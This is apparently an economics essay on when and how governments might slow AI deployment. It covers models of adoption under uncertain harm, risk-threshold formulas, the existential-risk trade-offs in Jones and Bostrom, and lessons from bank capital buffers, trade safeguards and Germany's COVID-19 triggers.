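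Compensation probably works best for people like the claims handlers, because a few large employers would dismiss them openly and in large numbers, so the government would know who they were. It works much worse for the 22-year-old whom an insurer would have hired if it had not bought an AI system, since nobody can say which applicant that was. Money also can't fully make up for the harm that Levy Yeyati weighs most heavily, permanent exit from working life, because it includes isolation and poor health, which people can suffer even on a full income.

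### Waiting to find out whether a technology is dangerous

The models so far concern people who lose income because a technology works. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) instead models a technology that may turn out to be harmful, for example through disinformation, cyberattacks or mass unemployment. The technology improves faster than the one it replaces, but if it proves harmful, some of the sectors that have adopted it will not be able to go back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may never be able to remove chatbots from classrooms, even if it becomes clear that pupils learn less with them.

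A sector should switch to the new technology when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*r* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*ₙ)].

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and *r* is the discount rate. The damage each year after a disaster is *d* times the output of the new technology. *μ* is the chance that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a danger would become apparent, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The left side is the gain from switching today, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

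Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that the old technology produces 100 a year and improves by 1 percent a year, while the new one produces 110. The discount rate is 5 percent, the chance of danger is 10 percent, a danger would become apparent at a rate of 10 percent a year, the chance of being stuck is 50 percent, and *d* is 2. If the new technology improves by 2 percent a year, the gain from switching is 10 and the expected loss is about 31, so the sector should wait.

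Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of danger, which falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent after five years. The new technology's lead also grows, so the sector should switch after about six and a half years. Sectors where a disaster would do less damage should go first, so adoption across the economy is gradual and speeds up as confidence grows.

A technology that improves faster can justify a longer wait before adoption. In the same example, the sector should switch after about eight years if the new technology improves by 4 percent a year, and after eleven if it improves by 4.5 percent. Faster improvement makes the technology more useful, but also more destructive if it is dangerous, because the damage grows with its abilities. When most of the benefit lies in the distant future, a few years of delay lose only a small part of it. Faster improvement favours a longer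 wait when the damage exceeds the benefit and the period considered is long enough. In the first years, the new technology's growing lead can outweigh the extra danger.

Irreversibility is essential to this result. If every sector could always switch back, *η* would be zero, the right side would vanish, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. In the general case, firms would still adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which may be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company. Separate taxes for each sector could correct this. If that isn't possible, a government may do better to ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen, and let the others adopt it.

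### What if people learn only through use?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that a danger becomes apparent at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, examined the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He concludes that if regulators learn about harms from real use, there is generally a case for adopting AI faster, so that problems surface sooner and regulators can respond. The case is stronger when adoption is reversible.

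In the numerical example, a country that kept the new technology out of use for eight years would give up its benefits and learn nothing about whether it is dangerous, so its estimate of the chance of danger would still be 10 percent.

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into computer systems, but not how it will affect employment, so Gans's assumption is closer to the truth for the harms that phasing in job losses is meant to limit. But limited use may also mislead. If one small insurer dismisses 1,000 claims handlers and they all find work within months, that is weak evidence that 180,000 would, because crowding in the job market appears only at a scale where it is already doing damage.

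In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model a regulator who doesn't know how a firm learns about the benefits and harms of a new technology it is developing. The firm learns privately and keeps deciding whether to continue. The regulator looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result across every way the firm could be learning. That rule leaves development untaxed up to a fixed limit and then stops it.

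Leaving the firm untaxed keeps it as responsive as possible to bad news. The limit protects the public against a firm that becomes a little more optimistic each month on weak evidence and never stops. If the regulator also learns something, it can move the limit. This rule is more like a capability checkpoint than like Lehr and Restrepo's gradually declining taxes, and it applies to development rather than to the spread of a finished product through the economy. It is also designed for the worst case, so a regulator with a fair idea of how firms learn could do better on average with a more flexible rule.

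### From lost income to collapse

None of these models includes the harm that a collapse rule is meant to prevent. In the models of Lehr and Restrepo and of Beraja and Zorzi, people lose income, and in Levy Yeyati's they also leave the workforce. However many people this affects, the courts stay open and the government keeps collecting taxes and paying benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman do include a disaster, but they measure it as a loss of output, and the economy keeps growing afterwards. They assume that people would accept any gamble with a favourable average result, and they note that their way of weighing damage against consumption may not suit existential risks.

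Adding the risk of collapse could reverse the answer. In the version of the opening example with the better machine, automating at once is better by $2.25 billion. If a breakdown of public order would cost $1 trillion, pacing would be the better choice as long as it lowered the chance of a breakdown by more than 0.225 percentage points. If a breakdown would cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be 0.0225 points, a reduction far too small for any panel of forecasters to detect.

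## At what level of risk should deployment slow?

Slowing deployment pays when it prevents, on average, a bigger loss than it causes. Let *p* be the probability that AI brings about a collapse within some period, and *r* the share of that risk which slowing removes. *L* is the loss from a collapse and *C* the cost of slowing, both as percentages of a year's GDP. A government should then slow deployment when

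*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

which puts the threshold for *p* at *C*/(*rL*).

Suppose slowing costs 1 percent of a year's GDP and halves the risk, and a collapse costs 300 percent, as it would if a country lost half its output for six years. The threshold is then 1/(0.5 × 300), or about 0.7 percent. If a collapse costs only 30 percent, equal to a tenth of output for three years, the threshold rises to about 7 percent. If a collapse costs 300 percent but slowing removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold is about 3 percent.

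Of these inputs, *r* is the hardest to estimate, because no past data directly show how speed changes the risk. Setting a threshold for *p* alone requires assuming a value for *r*. The cost of slowing, *C*, is a net figure. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slower automation leaves people slightly better off overall, so *C* would be negative and slowing would be worthwhile even if the risk of collapse were zero.

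### When forecasters disagree

With the threshold at 0.7 percent, estimates of *p* between 0.1 and 10 percent can support opposite decisions. Slowing costs 1 percent of GDP. It prevents an expected loss of 0.15 percent of GDP if *p* is 0.1 percent, and 15 percent if *p* is 10 percent.

How an organiser combines the forecasts can determine whether deployment slows. If 18 of 20 forecasters put the risk of collapse at 0.1 percent and two put it at 10 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 1.1 percent. A government using the mean would slow deployment, while one using the median would carry on. The mean is the better choice if all 20 forecasters deserve equal trust, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability of collapse, and the median would be the same however high the two largest estimates were. But using the mean effectively lets those two forecasters make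 the decision, and it is hard to check whether they deserve as much trust as the others.

### Risk, capability and disruption

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Safety regulators already use such limits. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

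Regulators' limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so borrowing one of them for AI would be arbitrary. No panel of forecasters could tell those two probabilities apart for a social collapse.

Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions on their own. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do before further safety measures are needed. For example, a company would first decide how much extra risk of a biological attack is acceptable. It would then trace how a model might contribute to an attack, and work out how skilled at biology the model could become before the risk passed that limit. Testers can measure this skill much more reliably than anyone can estimate the risk.

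The computing power used in training is even easier to measure, but it is a much worse guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. The European Union's AI Act uses it this way, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The capability thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024 mainly covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. Tests in these areas do not measure social disruption. A system that settles insurance claims could stay below every threshold and still replace 240,000 people. A test of claims handling would not measure the disruption either, because the model would get the same score whether insurers installed it over one year or four.

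Koessler and colleagues describe one possible risk threshold that would count harm from malicious users but exclude harm to workers displaced by AI. They also warn against neglecting social disruption just because it is hard to measure.

A capability test could still provide an early warning. If a model can settle most claims at a tenth of a handler's cost, large layoffs have become possible, and a labour ministry has good reason to start preparing retraining places. It has much less reason to cap adoption, because firms often take years to use technology they could already buy.

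Indicators such as the number of former handlers out of work are much closer to the harm. Their drawback is that they move late.

### Acting before the limit

Suppose a labour minister wants no more than 100,000 former claims handlers to be out of work, and the number is doubling every year. Statisticians need three months to publish each count, the minister needs four months to impose a cap, and insurers need eight more to change plans they have already begun. In those 15 months the number grows by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. The minister must therefore act when the count reaches 42,000.

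In general, if the harmful level is *H*, the doubling time is *T* and the delay is *d*, the trigger belongs at

*H* × 2^(−*d*/*T*).

If the minister could cut the delay to six months, the trigger could rise to 71 percent of the limit. If the number of people out of work doubled every six months and the delay stayed at 15 months, the trigger would have to fall to 18 percent. In that case, a minister who had expected yearly doubling and waited until 42,000 people were out of work would end up with almost 240,000.

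Growth rates are also hard to project. Allen calculates that the share of American firms using AI rose by 68 percent in a year. If the number of unemployed handlers grew at that rate, the trigger should be set at 52 percent. But adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, so the number might level off at 60,000 even without a cap. A trigger at 42,000 would then have restricted insurers unnecessarily.

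Shortening the delay is better than lowering the trigger, because it reduces both dangers. A parliament could pass the law in advance, so that the minister only has to activate it. The ministry could also count the contracts that insurers sign for claims software, since they sign these long before they lay anyone off.

### What delay costs

In the formula, *C* includes everything lost by waiting. The best-known attempts to weigh that loss deal with a bigger gamble than job automation, in which advanced AI could make everyone much richer and healthier or kill everyone. They are mostly about whether and when to build or launch such systems, but they matter for a collapse rule because they show how strongly an acceptable level of risk depends on value judgements.

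In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year people use it but carries a yearly risk of human extinction. He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worthwhile if six times the yearly risk is less than 10 percent. At today's living standards, the highest acceptable risk is therefore about 1.7 percent a year.

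That limit falls as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How quickly it falls depends on the utility function, which describes how wellbeing rises with consumption. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, people should then use the AI for 40 years, which would multiply their consumption by 55 but expose them to a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, they should stop much sooner. In Jones's middle case, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, they stop after four and a half years and accept a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not start with either utility function.

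Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in return for different benefits:

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Growth of 10 percent a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

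In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, because people already have nearly all the well-being that wealth can provide. Longer lives raise it greatly because they directly offset the risk of death.

These figures would be far too high as thresholds for slowing deployment. Jones compares using AI with not using it, and he acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. A government that slows deployment gives up only the benefits AI would have brought during the delay, which are usually much smaller than the total benefits of the technology. Someone willing to accept a 4.9 percent risk to get AI at all could still sensibly wait a year to reduce that risk to 3 percent.

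In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models delaying the launch of superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Judged by life expectancy alone, launching it would then be better than never launching it if the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33 percent.

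The best delay depends mainly on how much people reduce the risk while they wait, which *r* represents in the simpler formula. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put the best delay at zero for an initial risk of 5 percent, eight months for 20 percent, and more than nine years for 50 percent. If research achieves nothing, waiting is worthwhile only if launching would mean almost certain death.

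Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system is built, when researchers can study it. He therefore favours developing capabilities quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not claim that this settles what governments should do.

The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 article showed that very long delays could be best for them if the delays lowered the risk of extinction. A reply in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That doesn't justify doing so. Counting future people's interests does not rule out all risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment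 risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, which faces other dangers while it waits.

Some critics reject the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom interprets Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) makes a more useful objection. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that some opponents of restraint admit there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down, and that if they would refuse to slow down even then, they are planning to die in those scenarios. He accepts that delay has real costs, and particularly emphasizes having the option to slow down if the evidence gets worse.

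We can use the formula to estimate what that option is worth. Suppose the current estimate of *p* is too low to justify slowing, but there is a 5 percent chance that it will later rise to 2 percent. Slowing would then prevent an expected loss of 3 percent of GDP at a cost of 1 percent, for a net gain of 2 percent. A 5 percent chance of that gain is worth 0.1 percent of GDP. A government could reasonably spend up to that much now on better data and the legal power to impose a limit.

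Supporters of precaution often add that a delay can be ended, whereas a collapse may be permanent. Bostrom replies that delay is also irreversible for people who die of disease while they wait, and about 170,000 people die every day from all causes. But a limit causes this harm only if it holds up medicine. Slowing the automation of insurance claims would not delay cures, and a government could exempt medical research from a wider limit. His argument is therefore much stronger against slowing all advanced AI than against capping the automation of particular jobs.

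A society may also decide to treat very large losses as worse than their size implies. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. If a government applied the same rule, raising the loss from 30 to 300 percent of GDP would lower the opening threshold from about 7 percent to 0.07 percent. Without the rule, the threshold would fall only to 0.7 percent. This extra caution may be justified because a collapse can destroy the institutions a country needs to recover. But it also lets people justify slowing almost anything by imagining a large enough loss.

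### Living with false alarms

At a threshold of 0.7 percent, about 1 in 150 cases would end in collapse without a slowdown, and slowing would prevent half of those collapses. A government that slowed deployment exactly at the threshold would therefore prevent about one collapse for every 300 slowdowns. The rule would still break even, because a collapse would cost 300 times as much as a slowdown. But the government could not show voters which collapse it had prevented, and after five slowdowns they might reasonably want to abolish the rule.

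Losing their support would itself do harm. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If that danger effectively doubles the harm of each slowdown, the threshold should also double, to about 1.3 percent.

A government can reduce the cost of false alarms by starting with a milder measure. Suppose a partial limit costs 0.1 percent of GDP and removes a tenth of the risk. If a collapse would cost 300 percent of GDP, the limit is worth imposing once *p* passes 0.33 percent. The full slowdown costs another 0.9 percent of GDP and removes another four tenths of the risk, so it is worth adding only once *p* passes 0.75 percent.

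Many safety regulators combine two thresholds in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues describe a British approach that treats risks above the higher threshold as unacceptable, whatever it costs to reduce them. Between the two thresholds, an operator must reduce the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics consider that phrase vague, especially for a harm as hard to estimate as collapse. A labour ministry could instead set specific measures for each threshold. For example, it could require monthly reports from insurers and fund more retraining places once risk passes the lower threshold, and impose the cap on automation only above the higher one.

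### When to speed up again

If the same threshold governs slowing and resuming, small errors in the risk estimate can keep switching the policy on and off. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 percent and the estimate wavers between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from one quarter to the next. Insurers would repeatedly gain and lose permission to automate, and couldn't plan layoffs or retraining. A lower threshold for resuming, such as 0.4 percent, would prevent this, but the limit would sometimes stay in force longer than the formula justifies.

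Low unemployment under a cap is also poor evidence that lifting the cap is safe. With a cap of 60,000 automated posts a year, hardly any handlers would be out of work, but that might be because of the cap. The minister needs to estimate what would happen without it, which depends on how many handlers can now find other work or retire each year. If better retraining has raised that number from 60,000 to 90,000, the cap can rise to 90,000, even though unemployment among handlers has not changed.

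Carlsmith expects that under an international agreement, approving further AI progress would be much harder than halting it. The countries involved would have to judge whether a more capable model was safe, possibly by sharing algorithms they want to keep secret. A limit on job automation avoids much of this difficulty, because officials can lift it without examining the model.

A rule can also specify from the start how a later decision will be made. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. In its model, taxes alone do worse because developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator can't observe them.

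A temporary limit may become permanent if no date is set for reviewing it. Bostrom describes how people could postpone a launch every time the chosen day arrived. A government can prevent this by making a limit expire after, say, two years unless officials show that lifting it would still be too risky. That default suits a cap meant to reduce ordinary job loss. If the feared harm is a lasting collapse, it may be safer to keep the limit until there is good evidence that lifting it is safe, since lifting it too early could do much more harm than an extra year of delay.

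### Fixed rules and judgement

The main advantage of fixing a threshold in advance is that nobody yet knows whom it will hurt. Once insurers have bought the software and promised savings to their shareholders, they have a strong reason to argue that a 3 percent risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues see this as one argument for thresholds. They see another in the danger that officials will commission estimates and then ignore them.

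But a binding threshold also gives people a reason to distort the estimate. An insurer close to a limit could reclassify its claims handlers as customer advisers, and a company assessing its own model could choose the most optimistic assumptions. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and splitting the estimate into parts. One group might estimate how many handlers will lose their jobs, another how many will find new ones, and another how likely unrest is if they don't. Each group would find it harder to aim for a convenient result because it wouldn't know how its answer affected the final decision.

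Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. That is sensible for a measure as costly as a national slowdown, but a threshold that only informs a minister may change nothing. A stronger compromise would require the minister either to impose the cap within 30 days after the estimate passed the threshold or to publish the reasons for refusing. Cheaper and easily reversible steps, such as collecting more data or opening retraining places, could follow automatically, because a mistake would do little harm.

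## How have numerical triggers worked in banking, trade and public health?

Bank regulators, trade ministries and health authorities have all tried to tie the speed of an activity to a measure of danger, but none of them has based its decisions on a number alone for long.

| | Bank capital buffer | Trade safeguards | German COVID-19 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Banks stop lending when a credit boom ends | Serious injury to a domestic industry | Overloaded contact tracing and hospitals |
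| Indicator | Credit relative to GDP, compared with its trend | Imports, sales, output, profits, jobs | New cases per 100,000 people in seven days |
| Threshold | 2 to 10 percentage points above trend | No fixed number | Between 35 and 165 |
| Action | Banks must hold more capital | Temporary tariff or quota | Closures, contact limits, curfews |
| Who decides | Usually the central bank | An investigating authority and the government | Federal and state leaders, later parliament |

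### Banks and the credit gap

In a boom, banks make many loans that borrowers can repay only while times are good. When the boom ends, losses reduce the banks' capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs them. To stay above the legal minimum, banks then cut lending, even to sound businesses, which makes the downturn worse.

After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, designed a countercyclical capital buffer. Banks build it up when credit is growing too fast, and regulators release it when trouble comes. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) defines the indicator, called the credit-to-GDP gap, as

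gap = 100 × credit / GDP − trend.

Credit includes all the debt of households and non-financial companies. The trend is a smooth line that a statistical filter fits to past values of the ratio, using only data available at the time. If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the guide sets the buffer at zero. From there it rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent at a gap of 10 points, so between the two thresholds

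buffer = 0.3125 × (gap − 2).

The result is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which risky loans count more heavily than safe ones. Regulators announce increases up to 12 months ahead so banks have time to raise the money, but cuts take effect immediately.

For example, in the second quarter of 2006, British private credit was £1,789 billion and GDP was £1,286 billion, a ratio of 139.1 percent. The trend was 129.4 percent, so the gap was 9.7 points and the buffer would have been 2.4 percent. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have needed another £2.4 billion of capital by the middle of 2007, just before the crisis began. The gap had first passed 2 points in 2004, so banks could have started building the buffer much earlier.

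The same indicator would have been useless for deciding when to release the buffer. By early 2009 the British gap had reached 23.8 points, because GDP was shrinking while the stock of credit was still growing. A regulator who followed the formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum in the middle of the crisis. The Basel Committee therefore asks regulators to use judgement and to look at other signs of stress, such as loan losses and the cost of bank funding. A pacing rule for AI might also need one indicator for slowing deployment and another for speeding it up again.

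The Committee chose its thresholds by checking them against 24 past banking crises. It wanted the lower threshold to give two or three years' warning, and the upper one to put the buffer at its maximum before the worst crises. The guide still missed some crises. It gave no warning before German banks got into trouble in 2007, because their losses came largely from abroad. Germany's gap the year before was about −11 points.

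Under Article 136 of a 2013 European directive, *Setting countercyclical buffer rates*, each member state must designate an authority to calculate the guide every quarter. The authority uses the guide as a reference for its own judgement and does not have to follow it. *The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020) compared policies in 33 countries and found that decisions matched the guide in relatively few cases. Several countries, including Britain and Ireland, required a buffer although their gaps were far below zero. Others, including France and Sweden, set a lower buffer than the guide indicated.

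*From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) found no significant relationship between the guide and the buffers that European regulators chose from 2015 to 2023. The credit figures behind the guide explained only about 5 percent of the variation in buffers. Buffer rates were about 0.4 percentage points higher where banks did not help pay for their own supervisor. This could reflect banks' influence, though the result is only weakly significant.

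Döme and Sigmund calculate that following the guide would have made banks in the European Union build up as much as €290 billion of extra capital by the end of 2006, compared with the roughly €240 billion that governments later spent on supporting financial institutions. This comparison overstates the guide's benefit, because capital in a Spanish bank does not cover losses in a German one, and the guide would have required no buffer for lending within Germany. The maximum buffer would also have been too low in Britain. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites Bank of England analysis that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to keep lending through the crisis.

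The first widespread release of buffers came in 2020, in response to a pandemic that no credit indicator could have predicted. Fifteen of the 33 countries had announced a buffer by the end of 2019. Almost all of them then cut it, but many had little to release. Germany had announced a buffer of 0.25 percent in 2019 and withdrew it before the notice period ended, so its banks never had to hold it.

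The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) found some evidence that releasing capital helped banks keep lending, but could not easily separate this from the effect of huge government support for borrowers. The Basel Committee (2022) later concluded that lower capital requirements had supported lending. The evidence was weaker for the countercyclical buffer itself, perhaps because countries had used it so little.

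Many regulators responded by requiring a buffer without waiting for the indicator. At least 17 jurisdictions have introduced or are introducing a buffer of 0.5 to 2 percent that applies in normal times, according to the Basel Committee. They want a buffer they can release when an unexpected shock comes, and they doubt they can spot rising risk early enough. Hong Kong had to change its law in 2023 to do this, because until then it could require a buffer only when credit growth was excessive.

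A labour ministry could do the same by keeping some retraining places open regardless of the unemployment figures. That would cost money in years when nobody needed them, but it would avoid the kind of delay that left German banks without a buffer in 2020.

The countercyclical capital buffer is weaker evidence for limiting the speed of AI deployment, because its main purpose is to help banks survive a downturn. The Basel Committee calls any slowing of the credit boom a side benefit. The buffer is therefore more like OpenAI's proposal for a safety net that expands automatically than Dimon's idea of phasing in driverless trucks.

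### Import limits with an end date

Trade safeguards slow imports directly. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect in 1995, a country may restrict imports of a product if those imports have increased so much that they cause or threaten "serious injury" to the domestic industry. The reasoning resembles Polanyi's argument about enclosure, since the country accepts the change but delays it so people can adjust.

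The agreement defines serious injury as a significant overall impairment in the industry's position and gives no number. An investigating authority must hold a public inquiry and examine the growth of imports, their market share, and the industry's sales, production, productivity, use of capacity, profits and employment. It must also show that imports caused the injury, and may not count harm from other causes, such as falling demand. In the United States, the International Trade Commission investigates and the president decides what to do.

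WTO rules let countries charge an extra duty on some farm products when imports pass a numerical trigger. If imports supply more than 30 percent of a country's market, for example, the trigger is roughly 105 percent of average imports over the previous three years. The country doesn't have to prove injury, but the extra duty can be no more than a third of the normal tariff and expires at the end of the year. Negotiators accepted an automatic trigger for this small, brief measure but demanded an investigation for larger ones.

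Ordinary safeguards also have strict time limits. A measure can last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and developing countries get two more. If it lasts more than a year, the government must relax it at regular intervals, and if it lasts more than three, the government must also review it by the halfway point. To extend it, the authority has to find that it is still necessary and that the industry is adjusting. When it ends, the country generally must wait as long as the measure lasted before protecting the same product again.

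In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed steel tariffs that, for many products, were to fall from 30 percent in the first year to 24 percent in the second and 18 percent in the third. In November 2003, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the American authorities had not adequately explained how the legal conditions for the tariffs were met. Bush ended them the next month, while the European Union was threatening to retaliate. Outside review can stop a government from interpreting a vague test too loosely, but in this case it took 20 months.

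There is little evidence that protected industries use the time well. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Has Trade Protection Revitalized Domestic Industries?* (1986) examined textiles and clothing, steel, footwear and cars, and concluded that protection had failed to make them internationally competitive. Some of that protection took forms other than safeguards, and all of it predated the WTO's time limits. Industries that ask for help are often already in decline, so their failure to recover does not prove that the extra time was worthless.

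In 1983 the United States raised its tariff on heavy motorcycles from 4.4 to 49.4 percent, with cuts planned each year for five years. Harley-Davidson, the usual example of success, recovered so well that it asked the government to end the protection a year early. *Did US Safeguards Resuscitate Harley-Davidson in the 1980s?* (Kitano and Ohashi, 2009) estimates that the tariff accounted for only a fraction of the recovery in sales, because few buyers saw Japanese motorcycles as a close substitute, and finds little evidence that it led Harley to restructure. Japanese manufacturers also avoided the tariff, which began at 700 cc, by bringing out models with engines just below that size. A rule that capped automation only at insurers with more than 500 claims handlers would similarly encourage insurers to stay just below the threshold.

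Safeguards can be expensive, too. Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020) estimate that the tariffs the United States imposed on washing machines in 2018 created about 1,800 jobs and cost consumers roughly $815,000 a year per job. Most of the jobs were at American factories belonging to Samsung and LG, whose exports had prompted the tariffs.

Time limits don't always end trade protection. In October 2025, as the European Union's steel safeguard neared its eight-year limit, the European Commission proposed replacing it with smaller quotas and a 50 percent tariff on imports above those quotas.

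A cap on automated claims posts could borrow much of this design, including the inquiry, the fixed term and the yearly relaxation, but the condition for an extension would need more care. A steel company that wants longer protection has a reason to modernise, whereas claims handlers don't control whether the ministry's retraining programme works. If the programme failed, a rule copied from trade law would remove the cap when the handlers most needed it.

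### Germany's moving thresholds

On 6 May 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's 16 states agreed that a district would have to impose new restrictions if it recorded more than 50 new infections per 100,000 residents in seven days. They based the number on how many cases local health offices could trace. The states had promised at least five tracers for every 20,000 residents. At the threshold, a team of five would have ten new cases a week, each with a list of contacts to call.

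| Date | Cases per 100,000 in seven days | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 50 | Restrictions in the district |
| October 2020 | 35 and 50 | First restrictions at 35, stricter ones at 50 |
| February 2021 | 35 | Shops may reopen below this level |
| March 2021 | 50 and 100 | Shops open below 50, by appointment up to 100, and mostly closed above it |
| April 2021 | 100 and 165 | Curfews and contact limits above 100, schools closed to most pupils above 165 |

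The local trigger had an early test in June 2020, when more than a thousand workers at a meat plant in Gütersloh district tested positive. The state government locked down the whole district. Two weeks later, a court suspended the order because officials could by then have distinguished between places with many infections and places with few. A national limit on AI adoption in response to layoffs in one occupation would face the same objection.

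When parliament wrote the thresholds of 35 and 50 into law in November 2020, the national rate was well above both and the whole country was already in a partial lockdown.

On 10 February 2021, Merkel and the state leaders agreed that shops could reopen once the rate was stable below 35. They justified this cautious figure by the spread of more infectious variants. Three weeks later the national rate had barely changed, at about 65, and the variants had spread further. But shopkeepers wanted to open, many people were tired of the lockdown, and two states were about to vote. The leaders then let shops open fully below 50 and by appointment up to 100, although health offices had not doubled their capacity to trace contacts.

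They also agreed on an "emergency brake", under which a region above 100 for three days in a row would return to stricter rules. When infections rose in March, several states applied it late or found exceptions. Merkel criticised them on television, and in April parliament made the brake a federal law that took effect automatically. Parliament also lowered the bill's threshold for closing schools from 200 to 165, close to the national rate at the time.

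Politicians raised one threshold and lowered another within two months, and neither change followed from new evidence about how many infections the health system could handle. Publishing the numbers still did some good, because everybody could see that they had changed the rule and that some states were ignoring it.

The automatic law applied for about two months, and infections fell steeply in that time. Researchers disagree about whether the law caused the fall. Statisticians at the University of Munich found in May 2021 that changes in the virus's reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, did not coincide with the start of the national restrictions. The *StopptCOVID* study (2023) by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, linked stricter rules to slower spread over the pandemic as a whole, although other statisticians have criticised its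 methods. A government-appointed committee of experts said in 2022 that Germany had collected too little data to judge most individual measures.

It is hard to tell whether restrictions triggered by high infections work, partly because people also become more careful on their own when infections are high. A labour ministry that capped automation after a wave of layoffs would have the same problem, because some insurers would have slowed their automation anyway after the bad publicity.

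The meaning of the indicator also changed. More testing found more cases, and once most older people were vaccinated, 50 cases per 100,000 led to far fewer deaths than before. In September 2021 Germany switched to hospital admissions as its main measure, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 weekly admissions per 100,000 people applying from November. Admissions were a closer measure of the harm people cared about, but hospitals often reported them late, so the latest figures were regularly too low. AI adoption figures can also change in meaning, since a firm that "uses AI" in 2026 may be doing something very different from one that did in 2023.

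### What these systems had that AI lacks

The Basel Committee could test its thresholds on decades of data, including a British series that goes back to 1963. Nobody can test an AI threshold this way, because no country has yet had a breakdown caused by rapid automation. Even with all that data, the Basel guide missed crises and failed to win regulators' trust, so an AI threshold based on almost no data should be provisional, with a date for revising it.

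Germany's first threshold is a better model here because it was based on how much work health offices could do, not on past pandemics. The cap of 60,000 automated claims posts a year likewise equals the number of handlers who leave the job each year. This method works for job losses because the ministry can count the places available, but not for collapse, because nobody knows how much unemployment a political system can withstand.

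In all three cases, officials also had some idea of what they were trying to prevent, because bank failures, factory closures and full hospitals had happened before. They mostly argued about when to act and how strongly. With AI, people still disagree about whether the main danger is unemployment, fake news or something nobody has thought of. An indicator chosen for one of these dangers may give no warning of another, just as the credit gap gave no warning of the pandemic.

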